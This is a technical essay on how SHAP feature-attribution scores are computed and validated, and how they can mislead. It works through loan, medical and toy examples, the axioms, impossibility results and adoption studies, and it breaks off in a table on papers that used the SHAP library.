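# Validating SHAP and other post-hoc feature attribution explanations

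## What SHAP computes and what it can be right or wrong about

A machine learning model takes inputs, called features, and returns a prediction. A lender's model, for example, might take an applicant's income and credit history and return a decision on a loan. A feature attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. Post-hoc methods compute these scores from a finished model without changing it. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is one of the most widely used. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based it on a rule for dividing credit among the members of a team that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in the early 1950s.

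Part of the demand for explanations comes from law. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) cites the "right to explanation" in the EU's data protection regulation and the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants.

A lender can check a model's predictions by waiting to see who repays, but it can't check SHAP scores this way because nobody observes how much an applicant's income contributed to a decision. Validating the scores requires other evidence, and what counts as evidence depends on what the user takes a score to mean.

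### Scores for one prediction, rankings for a whole model

SHAP scores are local, meaning they concern one prediction for one person. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the rejection of a particular loan application as a typical case for a local explanation. They contrast it with global questions about general patterns, such as which features govern how galaxies form.

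To get a global ranking out of local scores, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left|\phi_j^{(k)}\right|$$

Here $\phi_j^{(k)}$ is the score of feature $j$ for person $k$, and $n$ is the number of people. The familiar SHAP importance plot is a bar chart of these averages. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative scores from cancelling, but the resulting average hides the direction of an effect and how many people it affects. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found that in a model of mortality risk for 14,407 Americans, a feature could rank low and still matter enormously for a few individuals. They recommend plotting a dot for every person alongside the bars.

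Three other kinds of attribution are common in the same literature. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), fits a simple, often linear, model to the complex model's behaviour near a single input. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient of the model's output (its rate of change with respect to each feature) along a path, usually a straight line, from a reference input to the actual one. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in that pixel.

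### The Shapley formula and the value function

Shapley's rule answers a question about teams. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees choose to work that day. To find one employee's share, take every group of colleagues she might join, note how much the profit rises when she joins it, and average the rises with suitable weights. With features in place of employees, the rule reads:

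$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. $S$ runs over every coalition (group of features) that leaves out $i$, including the empty one, and $|S|$ is the number of features in it. The function $v$ gives the value of a coalition, so the square bracket is the change in value when $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is the weight, and the exclamation marks are factorials (3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1). The weight equals the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is also the average change in value when $i$ is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

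The formula needs a value for every coalition, and a model that expects an income and a credit history cannot run on the credit history alone. Somebody has to decide what the model's output counts as when some features are unknown. That rule is the value function. A common one keeps the applicant's own values for the features in $S$, borrows the rest from a reference example, runs the model on the hybrid, and averages over many reference examples:

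$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S})$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the applicant, $B$ is the background data (the reference examples), and $b_{\bar S}$ contains example $b$'s values for the features outside $S$. SHAP with this value function is called marginal or interventional SHAP. Conditional SHAP, also called observational SHAP, draws the unknown features from their distribution in the data given the known ones, and it can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way and then assumed the features were independent to make the calculation practical, so both versions are called SHAP.

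### A loan, worked in full

For example, a model with two features might output 1 (approve) if the applicant has a high income and no past default, and 0 (refuse) otherwise. In the population, half of all applicants have a high income, half have no past default, and the two features are independent, so the four combinations are equally common. These four kinds of applicant serve as the background data. The decision to explain is the model's approval of an applicant with a high income and no past default.

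| Known features | Output over the background data | Value of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 for one kind of applicant in four | 0.25 |
| High income | 1 whenever the record is clean, half the time | 0.5 |
| No past default | 1 whenever the income is high, half the time | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 always | 1 |

With two features both weights come to ½. Income can join the empty coalition, which raises the value from 0.25 to 0.5, or it can join the clean record, which raises the value from 0.5 to 1:

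$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 0.25) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) = 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375$$

The same sum gives 0.375 for the clean record. The scores add up to 0.75, the difference between the output for this applicant (1) and the average output over the background data (0.25). SHAP values always add up to this difference. Conditional SHAP would give the same numbers here because the coin flips are independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent.

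Repeating the calculation for the other kinds of applicant gives the full picture of the model as SHAP presents it.

| Applicant | Output | Score for income | Score for default record |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, no default | 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| Low income, no default | 0 | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| High income, past default | 0 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| Low income, past default | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

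Each row sums to the output minus 0.25. The mean absolute score is 0.25 for both features, so they tie in the global ranking. In the second row, a refused applicant still gets positive credit for a clean record, because a clean record raises the average output when income is unknown.

### What the background data do to the scores

Changing the background data can change the scores even when the model and the applicant stay the same. Suppose the bank takes its reference examples only from high-income applicants. The model approves half of them, so the value with no features known is 0.5. Learning that the applicant's income is high leaves the value at 0.5, and learning that the record is clean raises it to 1. Income therefore scores 0 and the clean record scores 0.5, although the model never approves an applicant without a high income. If the bank uses only previously approved applicants as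 its reference, every coalition is worth 1 and both features score 0.

All of these results are calculated correctly, but each set of scores compares the applicant with a different group. The first uses applicants in general, the second uses other well-paid applicants, and the third uses people who also got the loan. Chen and colleagues describe a medical version in which the reference examples come from older men, so the question becomes why this older man's risk of death differs from that of his peers.

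A careless reference can also make a score close to meaningless. Chen and colleagues take a linear model of height, weight and gender and use a row of zeros as the reference. Being male scores 0 if the programmer codes male as 0 and −10 if the programmer codes it as 1, even though the two models make identical predictions. Readers can't interpret a SHAP value without knowing its background data.

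### How KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP avoid computing every coalition

Two features form four coalitions, and $d$ features form $2^d$. The mortality model has 79 features, so each person has about 6 × 10²³ coalitions. That is too many for any computer to evaluate, so practical methods either sample the coalitions or exploit the structure of the model.

KernelSHAP, from the original paper by Lundberg and Lee, samples, and it works for any model. It relies on the fact that Shapley values are also the solution to a regression problem. For every coalition, write 1 for each feature it contains and 0 for each it lacks, and fit a sum of the form $\phi_0 + \phi_1 z_1 + \dots + \phi_d z_d$ to the coalition values by weighted least squares. If the weight of a coalition is

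$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

then the coefficients are the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the fit has to pass through those two points. For the loan this means 0.25 at one end and 1 at the other, which leaves 0.75 for the two coefficients to share. The two single-feature coalitions have the same value and the same weight, so each coefficient is 0.375. The saving comes from fitting the regression to a random sample of coalitions. The result is then an estimate, which varies from run to run and approaches the exact value as the sample grows.

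TreeSHAP works only for decision trees and models that combine them, such as random forests. A decision tree sends each case through a series of splits to a leaf, which holds the prediction. The algorithm moves down the tree and tracks what proportion of coalitions of each size would follow each branch, so it doesn't have to list the coalitions one by one. Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that it could explain a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

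The word "exact" means something different for each of the two versions of TreeSHAP. Interventional TreeSHAP gives exact marginal SHAP values for the background data the user supplies. Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no separate background data. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. It computes the sum over coalitions exactly, but the values in that sum are approximations, so Chen and colleagues class the result as a biased estimate of conditional SHAP values.

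A loan tree that splits first on income and then on default record shows where the bias comes from. When only the applicant's clean record is known, the algorithm weights the income branches by the share of all applicants who have high incomes. Conditional SHAP requires the share among applicants with clean records. The two shares are equal if income and default record are independent, which they would seldom be in real credit data.

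### Four claims a user may make from a SHAP plot

An approved applicant's plot shows two bars of 0.375. The narrowest claim it can support is that 0.375 is the correct SHAP value for this model, this applicant and this value function. This is a claim about estimation accuracy, meaning whether the arithmetic is right. Where an exact method exists, researchers can check a sampling method against it. Chen and colleagues did this when they measured the errors of KernelSHAP and other estimators against Interventional TreeSHAP on datasets with 10, 79 and 280 features. Suppose a short run of KernelSHAP on a larger model returned 0.30 and 0.45 for two features whose exact scores are both 0.375. The estimates would be wrong, but a loan officer who only wanted to know whether both features counted would still reach the right conclusion.

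Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. They treat a heat-map of scores as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the model's decision than others. This claim can be false even if the scores were calculated correctly.

The loan scores correctly reflect that the model uses both features and treats them alike, but they are a much weaker guide to what the model would do with a different applicant. Suppose a second model starts at −0.5 and adds 0.75 for a high income and 0.75 for a clean record. For the same applicant and background data, it gives the same output of 1, base value of 0.25, and two scores of 0.375, so an officer cannot tell from this applicant's plot which model produced it. Yet a high income adds 0.75 for everybody in the second model, while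 in the loan model it adds nothing for a person with a past default and raises the output from 0 to 1 for a person without one.

Most people who open a SHAP plot want to know how the model behaves. One can consistently defend a SHAP value as only an average over coalitions, which cannot misdescribe anything if computed correctly, but this defense reduces faithfulness to estimation accuracy. Because any explanation simpler than the model loses information, Jacovi and Goldberg make the more helpful proposal to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

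A SHAP value can describe the model correctly and still mislead people about the world. Suppose repayment actually depends only on whether a person has defaulted before, and the model's income requirement is left over from an old policy. Income's value of 0.375 is still exact, and it correctly shows that the model uses income, but it would be wrong to conclude that well-paid applicants repay more reliably. Chen and colleagues explain that marginal SHAP changes the model's inputs, not the real things they represent. Sarpong and Commey consider confusing attributions with causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

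Even SHAP's inventors have drawn a conclusion about people from scores that describe a model. In their mortality model, the rare extreme scores all pointed towards higher risk, and Lundberg and colleagues took this to imply that there are many ways to die abnormally early and few to live abnormally long. They may well be right, but the scores alone don't establish it.

Users sometimes need to find a gap between the model and the world. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that an explanation that fails to match a causal structure can expose a potential concern. If the bank knows that income doesn't affect repayment, the bar for income reveals a rule the bank should drop. An explanation that left income out would match the facts about repayment but misrepresent the model, and the bad rule would stay in place.

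To call an explanation useful is to claim that people do a stated task better with it than without it. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels. In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do all or part of the real task, such as making diagnoses. They count success here as strong evidence because it directly tests the system's purpose. In human-grounded evaluation, people, often lay participants, do a simpler task. They might predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or work out what would have to change to get a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal property, such as how few features an explanation contains, as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it fits best once studies with people have validated the type of model or property.

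The SHAP values in the loan example are exact for both refused applicants, but they are a good guide to what to change for only one of them. An applicant with a low income and a clean record sees −0.375 for income, and a higher income would indeed secure the loan. An applicant with a low income and a past default sees −0.125 for each feature, and these values don't show that improving only one feature would achieve nothing.

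An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier that highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users trust the better-looking explanations and so make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its output. A loan officer could benefit in the same way from a display that looked sensible beside the model's good decisions and absurd beside its bad ones. The officer's improvement would be real, but it would not be evidence of how the loan model works.

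### Why plausibility is a separate matter

An explanation is plausible if it matches what a person expects. An officer who expects income and credit history to matter will find the two bars convincing. If the model had decided by postcode, she would have found a faithful plot strange and would not have questioned a false one that still showed income. Her approval by itself therefore supports none of the four claims.

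Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. They would exclude human judgements of quality from any test of faithfulness, because people cannot tell whether an explanation fits a model they do not understand, and would not need the explanation if they did understand the model.

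They also list Lundberg and Lee among the papers that conflate the two ideas, with some justification. Lundberg and Lee asked people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide credit among the inputs of very simple models. They assumed that a good explanation should match those given by humans who understand the model. In the 2018 follow-up, Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people a decision tree of the same form as the loan rule. A patient with both fever and cough had a disease risk of 80, against an average of 20. The most common answer gave each symptom 30 points of the 60-point difference, as SHAP does.

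The participants in these studies could see how the models worked, so the objection about opaque models does not fully apply. But because they could already see this, all they could add was an opinion about how to divide the credit.

One of the 2017 cases shows that such agreement may reveal little about a model's behaviour. A sickness score was 5 if the patient had only one of two symptoms, fever or cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither. For a patient with both symptoms, compared with a patient with neither, Shapley's rule gives each symptom +1, the average of its effect when added first (+5) and when added second (−3). Lundberg and Lee found that people's answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with the rival methods. Yet a plot with two bars of +1 suggests that curing either symptom would lower this patient's score, when it would actually raise it from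 2 to 5.

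## Whether the axioms make SHAP correct

The usual theoretical argument for SHAP is that a good attribution must satisfy a short list of conditions, or axioms, and that Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy them. By this argument, SHAP gives the correct attribution because SHAP values are Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee stated the uniqueness claim as a theorem. The conclusion is often put more weakly. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), a follow-up to their paper, describes uniqueness as "strong motivation" for using SHAP values.

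The published theorem is false but easy to repair. The harder problems are that it applies only once someone has chosen a value function, and that scores can satisfy every axiom and still mislead people about the model.

### The conditions

Lundberg and Lee's theorem covers explanations that give each feature one score and add the scores up. They impose three conditions.

Local accuracy requires the scores and the base value to sum to the model's output, as they do in the loan example.

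Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature that is absent from the input being explained. It is easily confused with a different condition, that features the model ignores must score zero. In a table with no missing values, every feature is present, so missingness has no effect.

Consistency requires that if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in a second model as in the first, its score in the second is no lower. Suppose the bank adds 0.2 to the loan model's output for everyone with a high income. Learning that the approved applicant's income is high now adds 0.1 more to every coalition, so a consistent method can't lower the income score. SHAP raises it from 0.375 to 0.475. According to *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, the attribution methods then in use for tree ensembles failed consistency but met the other two conditions.

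Shapley's rule has an older characterisation with four axioms, which carry over from teams to models.

| Axiom | For a team | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to what the whole team earns | Local accuracy |
| Symmetry | Two members who add the same to every group get equal shares | Two features that add the same to every coalition get equal scores |
| Dummy | A member who adds nothing to any group gets nothing | A feature that never changes a coalition's value scores 0 |
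| Additivity | A member's shares in two ventures add up to her share in the combined venture | A feature's scores in two models add up to its score in their sum |

In 1985 the game theorist H. Peyton Young showed that a monotonicity axiom can replace the dummy and additivity axioms. Lundberg and Lee's consistency axiom is Young's monotonicity applied to models. Young still needed symmetry, but Lundberg and Lee left it out because they believed that consistency implied it.

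### What happens without symmetry

Consistency doesn't imply symmetry, as Aaron Fisher showed in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*. SHAP gives equal weight to every order in which the features can be revealed. Fisher pointed out that any other weights also satisfy local accuracy and consistency, as long as they are nonnegative and sum to 1.

He gives the hypothetical example of a health worker screened for COVID-19. An analyst starts with a 10% probability of infection and reaches 98% after learning that the worker has no dry cough, has a fever and has tested positive on a nasal swab. The fever adds 10 percentage points if the analyst learns of it first, but only 3 if he learns of it straight after the swab result, when infection is already nearly certain. Averaging over all six orders gives the fever about 7 points, the swab 84 and the absence of a cough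 −3. If clinics always check for fever and cough before swabbing, the analyst could instead average over only the two orders that end with the swab, which gives 10, 83 and −5. Both sets of scores add up to 88 points, and both satisfy the published conditions.

A cruder example shows how much the conditions allow. Suppose we start with the SHAP values and add 5 to every income score and subtract 5 from every default score, both for the loan model and for every other model with these two features. Local accuracy and consistency still hold, because the totals stay the same and so does the order of any two models' scores for the same feature. But income would now get a score of 5 in a model that ignored it.

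In a University of Amsterdam bachelor's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, Van Batenburg (2025) reached the same conclusion with a two-feature counterexample. The value is 0 with neither feature known, 1 with either one alone, and 3 with both. The features are interchangeable, so symmetry requires a score of 1.5 for each. But a rule that always reveals feature 2 first meets all three of Lundberg and Lee's conditions while giving feature 1 a score of 2 and feature 2 a score of 1. Van Batenburg also found that Lundberg and Lee's printed formula violates local accuracy when some features are missing. He then proved a corrected theorem that adds symmetry and applies both symmetry and consistency only to the features that are present.

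In most settings the repair is easy to accept, because few people would want a score to depend on the order of the columns. Still, Fisher gives a reason to treat symmetry as a choice. A team can subtract the cost of recruiting each member from its profit, after which the order of recruitment is arbitrary, but no one can subtract the cost of an X-ray from the probability of a fracture. Doctors examine an arm before they X-ray it partly because they would learn little from examining it afterwards. SHAP gives both orders equal weight, so it can understate how much an examination contributes in practice.

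### Two answers for a copied feature

With symmetry restored, the theorem determines how to compute scores from coalition values, but not how to compute coalition values from the model. Each value function therefore has its own unique set of Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge this limit by stating uniqueness "for a given simplified input mapping".

For example, a model takes two inputs, returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input to explain is (1, 1), for which the model returns 1.

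| Known features | Value under marginal SHAP | Value under conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. Marginal SHAP keeps $x_2 = 1$ and draws $x_1$ independently, so the model returns 1 half the time. Conditional SHAP draws $x_1$ as it occurs when $x_2 = 1$, and then it is always 1. The marginal scores are

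$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0$$

and the conditional scores are

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.25$$

Both pairs of scores satisfy all the axioms. Under marginal SHAP, $x_2$ never changes a coalition's value, so the dummy axiom gives it 0. Under conditional SHAP, the two features add the same amount to every coalition, so symmetry gives them equal scores. The dummy axiom guarantees a score of 0 only for features that never change a coalition's value, and under conditional SHAP a feature the model ignores can still change it.

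The case for marginal SHAP is that it describes how the model uses its inputs. An auditor checking whether the model uses $x_2$ gets the right answer from the marginal scores but the wrong one from the conditional scores. Conditional SHAP gives this model the same scores as one that returns $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$, because the two models agree on every case in the data. This is a serious defect if the law forbids a lender to use $x_2$.

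But marginal SHAP can distinguish them only by running each model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Suppose a third model returns $10x_2 - 9x_1$, which also agrees with the original on every real case. Its marginal scores at (1, 1) are −4.5 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$, while its conditional scores remain 0.25 each. The marginal scores correctly reflect the coefficients in the formula, but they would be a strange account of the model for somebody who cares only about cases that can arise. The problem is worse for complex models, because nothing in training ensures sensible outputs on combinations missing from the training data.

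According to Sarpong and Commey's paraphrase of a theorem by Janzing and colleagues (2020), marginal and conditional SHAP values can differ by an arbitrary factor when two features are perfectly correlated. Janzing and colleagues argued that feature attribution should be reformulated as a causal question. This view fits marginal SHAP, which sets the model's inputs directly, as an experimenter would. Sarpong and Commey cite this work and recommend marginal TreeSHAP as the default for tabular data, along with a discussion of conditional scores when the correlation is structural, such as when one column is a function of another.

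Conditional SHAP is also hard to compute because it requires estimating how the unknown features are distributed given each combination of known ones, which is intractable except in special cases. Researchers approximate these distributions with Gaussian models or with generative models trained on the data, so the user has a second model to validate.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) offered another option, Baseline Shapley, which fills in unknown features from a single reference example. For the copied-feature model, it gives scores of 1 and 0 when the reference is (0, 0), and 0 and 0 when the reference is (1, 1). Fisher cites their work and that of Kumar and colleagues (2020) as part of an open debate about whether SHAP's definition has an interpretation that people can act on.

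Marginal and conditional SHAP both satisfy the axioms, so the axioms can't determine which one to use. I think the choice has to depend on the user's question. Marginal SHAP suits an audit of which inputs the model uses, while conditional SHAP suits a question about what someone can infer about the likely prediction from a known fact.

### What a score cannot reveal about nearby inputs

Even a user who has chosen and reported a suitable value function may infer more from a score than it supports. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that two common inferences are not safe in general: that a positive score for income means more income would raise the output, and that a score of zero means income makes no difference.

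The theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear in the paper's sense, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method satisfies local accuracy, with the average output over the background data as the base value. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

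A one-feature case contains most of the idea. An applicant earns £40,000, and the background data contain equal numbers of people who earn £20,000 and £60,000. Completeness leaves no freedom here: the score for income must equal the output at £40,000 minus the average of the outputs at £20,000 and £60,000. Three models might behave like this:

| Model | Output at £38,000 | Output at £40,000 | Output at £42,000 | Output at £20,000 and at £60,000 | Score for income |
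|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

A small raise helps the applicant under model A and hurts the applicant under model B, yet income has the same score in both. Models A and C give the same outputs for applicants near £40,000, but income has opposite scores in the two models. The score depends on the model's outputs at £20,000 and £60,000, which don't affect what a £2,000 raise would do.

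The general proof uses the same trick. For any behaviour near the input and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both by changing its behaviour outside that neighbourhood. The proof requires that the background data include values of the feature outside the neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models include ones that combine the chosen local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU neural networks of reasonable size meet the second requirement.

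They state the conclusion in the language of statistical tests. A user wants to decide between two local behaviours, such as rising and falling, and applies some rule to the scores. Sensitivity is the rule's chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its chance of not reporting it when the first is present. Both are worst cases over all the models in the class. For every rule based on complete and linear scores,

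$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss reaches this limit, with 0.5 on both. So a user who knows nothing about the model except the scores has no guarantee of doing better than guessing.

That is a worst case, and it doesn't show that any given SHAP plot is misleading. Training might favour models for which the scores work well. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and changed one feature at a time, typically by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. LIME and plain gradients did better on some simple tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that for one family of curves too simple for the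 main theorem to apply, the sign of the score disagrees with the slope of the curve at least a quarter of the time.

People make these inferences in consequential settings. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. Under the theorem, the values alone can't support that conclusion.

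If the model is linear, SHAP scores do identify its behaviour. For other models, the gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature. For larger changes, the user can run the model again with different inputs. For example, a loan officer can see how a £2,000 raise would affect the output by entering the higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues found that, once the task is well defined, repeated queries of this kind can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. Anyone with access to the model seems to have little reason to use SHAP for this question.

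### An irrelevant feature that outscores a relevant one

Another criticism is based on logic. In 2023, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva reported classifiers for which exact SHAP scores rank features that play no part in a prediction above features that determine it. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Olivier Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives a version small enough to check by hand. It uses a regression tree with two features, each 0 or 1, and treats all four combinations as equally likely.

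| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is again (1, 1). When $x_1$ is 1, the output is 1 whatever $x_2$ is, yet $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 0.25. Learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output from its average of 0.75 to 1, but learning it after $x_2$ lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the changes cancel. Learning $x_2$ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, and learning it second changes nothing.

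The claim that these scores are wrong depends on a particular definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient for the prediction if, with those features held at their current values, the output never changes noticeably however the others vary. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which nothing can be removed without making it insufficient. Here the only such set is $x_1$ alone, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not.

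For numerical outputs, the analyst must also decide how large a change counts as noticeable. Létoffé and colleagues count a change as noticeable only if it exceeds 0.5. But the output of 1.5 differs from 1 by exactly 0.5, so by their definition it should count as unchanged, which would make $x_2$ relevant. With a threshold of 0.25, the example works as they intend. The error doesn't affect the general argument, but it shows that relevance, like a SHAP value, depends on a choice by the analyst.

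The extension to regression answered the objection that the first counterexamples were classifiers, whose SHAP scores depended on treating class labels as numbers. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024), the outputs in the four rows are $1 - 6\alpha$, $1 + 2\alpha$, 1 and 1. For any positive $\alpha$, the relevant feature scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores $\alpha$, so the error can be arbitrarily large. The tree above is the case $\alpha = 0.25$. Létoffé and colleagues (2024) also report proofs that similar failures occur in arbitrarily many classifiers with yes-or-no inputs and in smooth regression models, including models whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate.

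A defender of SHAP could reply that $x_2$ does matter to this model, because changing it moves the output by 2 when $x_1$ is 0. SHAP averages over such cases, while the logical definition of relevance concerns only what guarantees the present output. I think this reply reasonably explains what the number means. But it doesn't justify the common reading of a zero as "no contribution", because $x_1$ is the only feature that can alter this prediction when changed alone.

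Létoffé and colleagues (2025) keep Shapley's formula and replace only the value function. In their version, a coalition has value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the tree, this gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. They prove that a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

Under the corrected scores, the loan applicant refused because of a low income despite a clean record gets 1 for income and 0 for the record, which is clearer than SHAP's −0.375 and +0.125. But the approved applicant and the applicant with a low income and a past default both get 0.5 for each feature, so the scores don't show that the approval needed both features while either one alone was enough for the refusal.

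The corrected scores can also be much harder to compute. For some families of logical circuits, fast algorithms exist for ordinary SHAP scores, but Létoffé and colleagues (2025) prove that computing the corrected ones is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt one exists. They offer sSHAP as a practical compromise. It replaces the model's output with 1 if it matches the prediction being explained and 0 otherwise, then runs the ordinary SHAP software. They compared the tools on all 112 possible inputs to six small decision trees. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and sSHAP never did. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the trees came from the researchers' own earlier collection of problem cases. The theorem about zero scores doesn't cover sSHAP, and they acknowledge that models with yes-or-no outputs can still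 produce misleading scores.

### What the axioms do secure

Once the user has fixed the model, the input, the output to explain and the value function, exactly one set of scores satisfies the repaired axioms. That gives software developers a definite target and makes the error in a KernelSHAP estimate well defined. Exact scores also have the advantages of local accuracy and consistency, which some other methods lack, although Sarpong and Commey note that sampling error can break consistency in a finite KernelSHAP run.

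Sarpong and Commey argue that no feature attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a study which reports "the Shapley value" of a feature without naming the value function has reported an underdetermined quantity. In 2026 they proposed a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions:

| Part of the study | What the researchers would report |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the exact output explained; what counts as a feature and how the plot transforms the scores; the background data |
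| The method | The value function; the sampling scheme or path; the axioms that hold and those that don't; the approximation error and random seeds |
| The evidence | The result of a sanity check; a measure of faithfulness or stability; the known failure modes that apply |

Their illustrative report for a credit-risk model is only a few lines long. The model is a boosted tree model with 14 columns, explained by exact marginal TreeSHAP against 1,000 reference examples from the training data. The failure modes section lists a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio, with a warning that marginal SHAP gives the pair too little credit for their joint effect.

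The checklist is a proposal by Sarpong and Commey that no professional body has adopted as a standard. Researchers could complete all ten items and still use a value function that doesn't suit their question, but their readers could see the mismatch.

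## Whether wide use and citations are evidence that SHAP works

Researchers also defend SHAP by citing its popularity. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) lists SHAP's "widespread adoption" among its reasons for choosing the method. *Response to “Addressing biases and limitations in feature attribution”* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) answers critics of the team's RNA research partly by calling SHAP a widely adopted approach. *What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) reports that the original SHAP paper had 12,740 citations on Google Scholar as of May 2023.

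There is a reasonable argument that SHAP's wide use is evidence that it works. Thousands of competent people have run it on models and data they know well, and plenty of them would be glad to publish a serious fault in a famous method. If SHAP had such a fault, somebody would have found it, word would have spread, and people would have switched to one of the many alternatives. People trust most of their software for roughly this reason, and that trust is usually justified.

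Wide use and citations are evidence that SHAP works only if adopters check the explanations they get and judge for themselves instead of copying each other. Someone must also be able to tell when an explanation is wrong.

### What popularity is worth with and without testing

An invented calculation shows how much depends on testing. Suppose that a method is as likely to be sound as unsound before anyone considers its popularity. Suppose also that 60% of sound methods become popular and 50% of unsound ones do too, because people mostly pick whatever is easy to install. Popularity then raises the probability that the method is sound from 50% to only 55%:

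$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{popular}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.55$$

If users test methods and drop most of the unsound ones, so that only 10% of those become popular, the same formula gives 86%. Both results depend on how much more often sound methods become popular than unsound ones, not on the number of users.

Even the 86% would apply only to what the users tested. If they tested whether the software returns the right averages, its popularity would be weak evidence that those averages are a good guide to the model's behaviour.

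### How often adopters check

Mainali and Weber reviewed papers by the researchers who make SHAP popular, those who apply a model to a practical problem, run SHAP or a similar tool on it, and call the result explainable. They found 487 English-language papers from 2016 to 2022 in the Scopus database, and 187 remained after they removed those without open access and read the rest. They counted almost anything as an evaluation of the explanations, including a case study, but 152 of the 187 papers (81%) had none.

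| Type of paper | Evaluated the explanations | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Used the SHAP library | 10 | 92 |
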